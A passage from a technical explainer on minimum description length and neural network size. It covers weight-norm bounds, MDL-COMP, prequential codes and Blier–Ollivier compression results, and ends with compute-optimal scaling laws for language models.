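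The formula supports this conclusion only in part. When C is below ½√(log n), or about 1.5 for 10,000 examples, the bound has another minimum at a smaller width. That minimum is the lower of the two once log n exceeds 16C². For C = 1, the bound is therefore lowest for a small network once there are more than about 9 million examples. The formula is also only an upper bound, so a falling bound does not prove that the error falls.

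Wang and Lin study ReLU networks with a penalty that is equivalent to weight decay. At a global minimum of their criterion, any two units that are active on the same training inputs must have parallel weights, so together they act as one unit. The complexity of the network therefore depends on the number of distinct directions. Up to constants, their bound on the error at new inputs is

$$S^2m^{-(d+3)/d}+(\sigma^2+S^2)\min\Big(\frac{md\log n}{n},\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\Big),$$

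where S is a norm of the target function.

For S = σ = 1, six inputs and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.44 with three units and 0.50 with five. It drops below 0.44 again from ten units onwards and approaches 0.41 as the width grows without limit. The peak is at five units, where the network has only 40 weights, because a penalty on the weights starts to give a better bound than a count of them at that width. The curve resembles double descent, but in double descent the peak occurs where the network can just fit every label. With a million examples, the narrower network has the better bound, 0.011 at 38 units compared with 0.018 for unlimited width.

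These theorems support a penalty on the size of the weights and allow any width, but they do not show that wider is always better. Wang and Lin also cite Neyshabur and others, who observed in experiments that such norms grew with network size and did not track the test error.

### Encoding only the important directions

A code can also be short for a very wide network if most changes to its weights hardly affect its outputs. Yoshinari Takeishi and Jun'ichi Takeuchi construct such a code in *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models*. Their network has d independent standard normal inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The weights into the hidden units are random, and Bob already has them. Training adjusts only the output weights v, whose squares sum to at most 1.

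Let J be the m × m matrix whose entry for two units is the average product of their outputs. Changing the output weights by u produces a mean square change of uJuᵀ in the network's predictions, so each eigenvalue of J is the mean square change produced by a unit step along its eigenvector. Dividing J by σ² gives the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information one label gives about the weights.

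When m is large, D = d(d+3)/2 directions in weight space account for 97.7% of the sum of all eigenvalues, however many units there are. One direction has an eigenvalue of about (2d+1)/(4π), and moving the weights along it adds a multiple of |x| to the network's output. Another d directions have eigenvalue 1/4 and add linear functions of the inputs. The remaining (d−1)(d+2)/2 have eigenvalue 1/(2π(d+2)) and add products of two inputs divided by |x|.

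Alice rotates v into these directions and rounds each of the D coordinates to a grid. For a direction with eigenvalue μ, the grid spacing is 2√(ασ²/(nμ)), where α is the multiplier in the Barron–Cover theorem. The grid has about √(nμ/(ασ²)) points, and the code length for that coordinate is the logarithm of this number. Alice sets all other coordinates to zero, which takes no bits. For d = 10, n = 10,000, σ = 1 and α = 2, the code is as follows.

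| Directions | Eigenvalue | Grid points | Nats per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 92 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 54 | 0.013 | 9 | 2.2 |
| all others | small | 1 | 0 |

The total is 159 nats for a network of any width. All grid points have the same code length, so the estimator picks the one that fits the labels best, regardless of the number of units.

Rounding adds at most α/2 nats per direction on average. With the code length multiplied by α, this gives 383 nats, or 0.038 per example. From this figure, the Barron–Cover theorem gives a risk bound with leading term of order d² log n/n.

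The neglected directions add about 0.023d/σ² to the bound, and this term does not shrink as n grows. In the example it is 0.23, six times the contribution of the code. The total of 0.27 is not far below 0.42, the largest possible divergence from predicting zero.

This remainder can be much smaller. Takeishi and Takeuchi's proof allows a squared error of 4 in every neglected coordinate. The code sets these coordinates to zero, and the squares of the true coordinates sum to at most 1, so the loss per example is at most the largest neglected eigenvalue divided by 2σ². Even if a single direction held all the remaining 2.3%, this bound would cut the remainder to a quarter. In a very wide network with d = 10, each neglected eigenvalue occurs at least 660 times because of rotational symmetry. None can then exceed about 0.0002, and the remainder is about 0.0001.

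Two other limits are harder to remove. First, the proof needs a very wide network. For d = 10, if the proof's unspecified constant is 1 and the tolerance for departures from the ideal directions is 0.1, m must exceed 10¹². Second, the code is short because the class of functions is simple. With a random first layer and a limit on v, the network computes little more than a quadratic function of its inputs. If the true function is something else, the bound gains a term for the distance between that function and the best such network. Wang and Lin prove that wide networks with random hidden units need a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Training the hidden units avoids this exponential growth.

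### MDL-COMP

Takeishi and Takeuchi limit the size of the weights in advance. Without a limit, the NML complexity of a linear model is infinite when the number of features d is at least n, because least squares then fits every possible set of labels perfectly. Dwivedi and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probability of the labels by a factor that falls with the squared weights, with a separate ridge penalty λᵢ for each eigenvector of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of inputs. They define MDL-COMP as the smallest expected excess length of such a code, plus ½ Σ log λᵢ for describing the penalties, all divided by n. The best penalty is λᵢ = σ²/wᵢ², where wᵢ is the component of the true weights along the i-th eigenvector, and the result is

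$$\text{MDL-COMP}=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,d)}\log\Big(\rho_i+\frac{\sigma^2}{w_i^2}\Big),$$

where ρᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue.

For independent Gaussian features, MDL-COMP grows roughly like d/n when the number of features d is below the number of examples n, and like log d when d is above n. Suppose n = 200, σ = 1, the squared true weights sum to 1, and each feature has a sum of squares of about 1 over the sample. MDL-COMP is then 0.15 nats per example for 20 features and 1.15 for 100. It is 3.8 for 2,000 features and 4.9 for 20,000, so this tenfold increase in features raises it by only about 30%.

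Nearly all of this growth comes from describing the penalties. The excess length without them is about 0.0025 nats per example for both 20 and 2,000 features. Dwivedi and colleagues also leave out the extra length needed to send the penalties to a fixed precision, which would add about ½ log n per example when d > n. Alice would need to know the true weights to choose the best λᵢ, so MDL-COMP is a theoretical measure rather than the length of a message she could send.

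The excess length without the penalties does bound the error. For the best λᵢ, the mean squared error at the training inputs is at most 2σ² times the excess length per example. (The published theorem omits the factor of 2 and so fails when the signal is weak.)

Their practical version uses a single λ and minimises

$$\frac{\lVert y-X\hat\theta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\rho_i}{\lambda}\Big),$$

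where θ̂ is the ridge estimate for that λ. Up to a constant, this is the code length of a Bayesian average over weights with a Gaussian prior of variance σ²/λ, so Bob can decode the message once Alice has sent λ. With as many examples as features, it gave a lower test error than cross-validation on 17 of the 20 data sets where cross-validation produced a result. Most of these fits used fewer than 20 examples, and the advantage disappeared with more data.

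### Codes that never write the weights down

Both codes apply to fixed features. A prequential code also covers networks with trained hidden layers, because Bob trains the network himself. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training method and a random seed. Alice encodes the first few labels without a network. Both then train on those labels, and Alice encodes the next block using the network's predicted probabilities. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels, at which point he also has the trained network.

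For example, a code for two coin tosses can predict heads with probability (h+1)/(t+2) after h heads in t tosses. Two heads then have probability ½ · ⅔ = ⅓, as do two tails, and each mixed result has probability ⅙. These four probabilities sum to 1, so Kraft's inequality holds without any correction. The excess length for two heads is log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, slightly more than the 0.92 nats of the NML code.

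The code length is also directly related to risk. If the examples are independent draws from one source, each block is new data for the network that encodes it. The expected code length per label is therefore the average risk, under log loss, of the networks trained along the way. Picking one of these networks at random, with probability proportional to the number of labels it encoded, gives that same risk on average. This guarantee holds without a factor α or a global minimum.

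In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared how well this code and others compress the labels of two image collections. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits. The two rows for stored weights leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the real totals are longer.

| Code | MNIST, 60,000 digits | CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 166 |
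| Weights stored as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45 |

The variational code is the bits-back code from the section on other losses, with an independent bell curve for each weight. Training minimises its length directly, but it was still several times longer than the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. It also tended to be shortest for small networks, and the network with the shortest variational code on CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy below 67%, against 93% for the network with the shortest prequential code. Blier and Ollivier could not explain the gap. They suspect poor optimisation, the restriction to independent bell curves, or the Bayesian code itself.

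Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, apply the bits-back argument to a neighbourhood of weights that give nearly the same outputs. The description length is minus the logarithm of the probability that random initial weights fall in that neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which gives a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits for each of its 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits it takes to store one. Their method tends to underestimate the neighbourhood's size, so the true description length is probably shorter. They found that overfitted networks had smaller neighbourhoods, and so longer descriptions, than networks that predicted well.

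Choosing a network's size by prequential code length requires no separate penalty, because a network that is too large for the data predicts the early blocks badly. Bad early predictions can also count against a network that eventually predicts well. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded each new label in fewer bits than a plain list after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length fell below the list's only after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduce this problem by letting Alice switch between models as the data accumulate, so she can start with a small network and move to a larger one.

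### How much the network has learned

The total code length is the area under the curve of prequential loss on each new label against the number of labels seen. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the part of this area above the curve's final level as the description length of the trained network. If the loss after t examples exceeds its limit by k/(2t), as in a regular model with k parameters, this part is about (k/2) log n, the traditional penalty. If the excess falls in proportion to 1/√t, this part grows in proportion to √n, as do the penalties on path variation. The description length of the network therefore depends on the learning curve, and the number of weights matters only through its effect on that curve.

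*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines the final level as the trained network's loss on test data. The excess description length is the prequential code length minus n times this loss. It is non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. For random labels it is about zero, because nothing in them helps to predict new ones. It can become negative when a network memorises its training labels and makes confident wrong predictions on new data. It also depends on the training method, so the same architecture can give different values.

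Yang and colleagues instead subtract the final network's loss on the training data, and call the difference the regret. If a network memorises 10,000 random binary labels, its training loss is near zero, so the regret is at least about 6,900 nats, while the excess description length is near zero or negative.

Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, while an estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25. The first correlation is high partly because of how the regret is defined. The regret per label is the average loss on unseen blocks minus the final training loss, which makes it a generalisation gap averaged over smaller sample sizes.

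Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. Although it does not depend on the network's ability to memorise other labels, it is empty because the description used in the proof also specifies which examples are for training and which are for testing. A PAC-MDL bound excludes an outcome only if the outcome's probability under a random split is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the description length. If a network is right on all training examples and wrong on all test examples, exactly one split produces this outcome. Including the split in the description always puts the threshold below the probability of a single split, so the bound never excludes even this network.

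### Choosing size by compute

Developers of large language models usually choose the number of weights by a different method. They train many small models, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to predict how larger models will perform. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this works because the loss follows power laws over many orders of magnitude. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights and obtained

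$$L(N,D)=1.35+\frac{205}{N^{0.283}}+\frac{16{,}597}{D^{0.435}},$$

where L is the loss on held-out text in nats per token, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which the model sees once.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) derives the best size by substituting the budget into a formula of this type and setting the derivative to zero. With Qin and colleagues' constants, the best N is proportional to the budget to the power 0.61.

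| Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 312 billion | 2.85 |
| 267 million | 62 billion | 2.53 |
| 534 million | 31 billion | 2.50 |
| 1.07 billion | 16 billion | 2.53 |
| 5.3 billion | 3.1 billion | 2.94 |

The loss is U-shaped in the number of weights and quite flat near the minimum. The outer rows extrapolate beyond the runs used for the fit. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found the same shape for models of molecules. Training on 20 tokens per weight came within 1% of the best loss at every budget.

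Under an earlier rule, models grew much faster than their data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* recounts how Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, overturned that rule by outperforming Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the resulting rule, which is to grow N and D roughly in proportion. This corresponds to a power of 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals of Qin and colleagues are consistent with powers from about 0.52 to 0.68, and the study of chemical models found 0.69.

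Developers use a scaling law to divide a compute budget between weights and tokens, whereas a penalty is used to judge how far to trust a network's fit to n labels. No term in the formula above increases with N, so without a budget the largest model always has the lowest predicted loss. Overfitting does not affect the loss because the model predicts each token before training on it. The sum of the token losses over the run is the prequential code length of the training text.

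Assuming the formula also holds part-way through a run, we can use it to estimate the description length of the best model in the table. The area above the final loss is about 16 billion bits, or 29 bits per weight, which is close to the space needed to store the weights. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 labels and the network together took less than one bit per label.

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of new text. Qin and colleagues extend it to a fixed corpus by counting a repeated token as a fraction of a new one. For a corpus of 12 billion tokens and a model of 600 million weights, their fit implies that repetition adds at most the equivalent of four more corpora of the same size. For 140 billion tokens and 7 billion weights, the limit is about one and a half.

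The amount of text still does not limit model size. At a fixed D, the value of repetition hardly depends on N in their fit, so the predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows. This is because they always train with good settings, including a weight decay that they chose by the loss on held-out text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists model size, the number of passes over the data and regularisation as the choices that remain when compute is plentiful and text is not. Qin and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Lovelace and others, which adds an overfitting penalty that depends on model size to describe runs in which further passes raise the loss.
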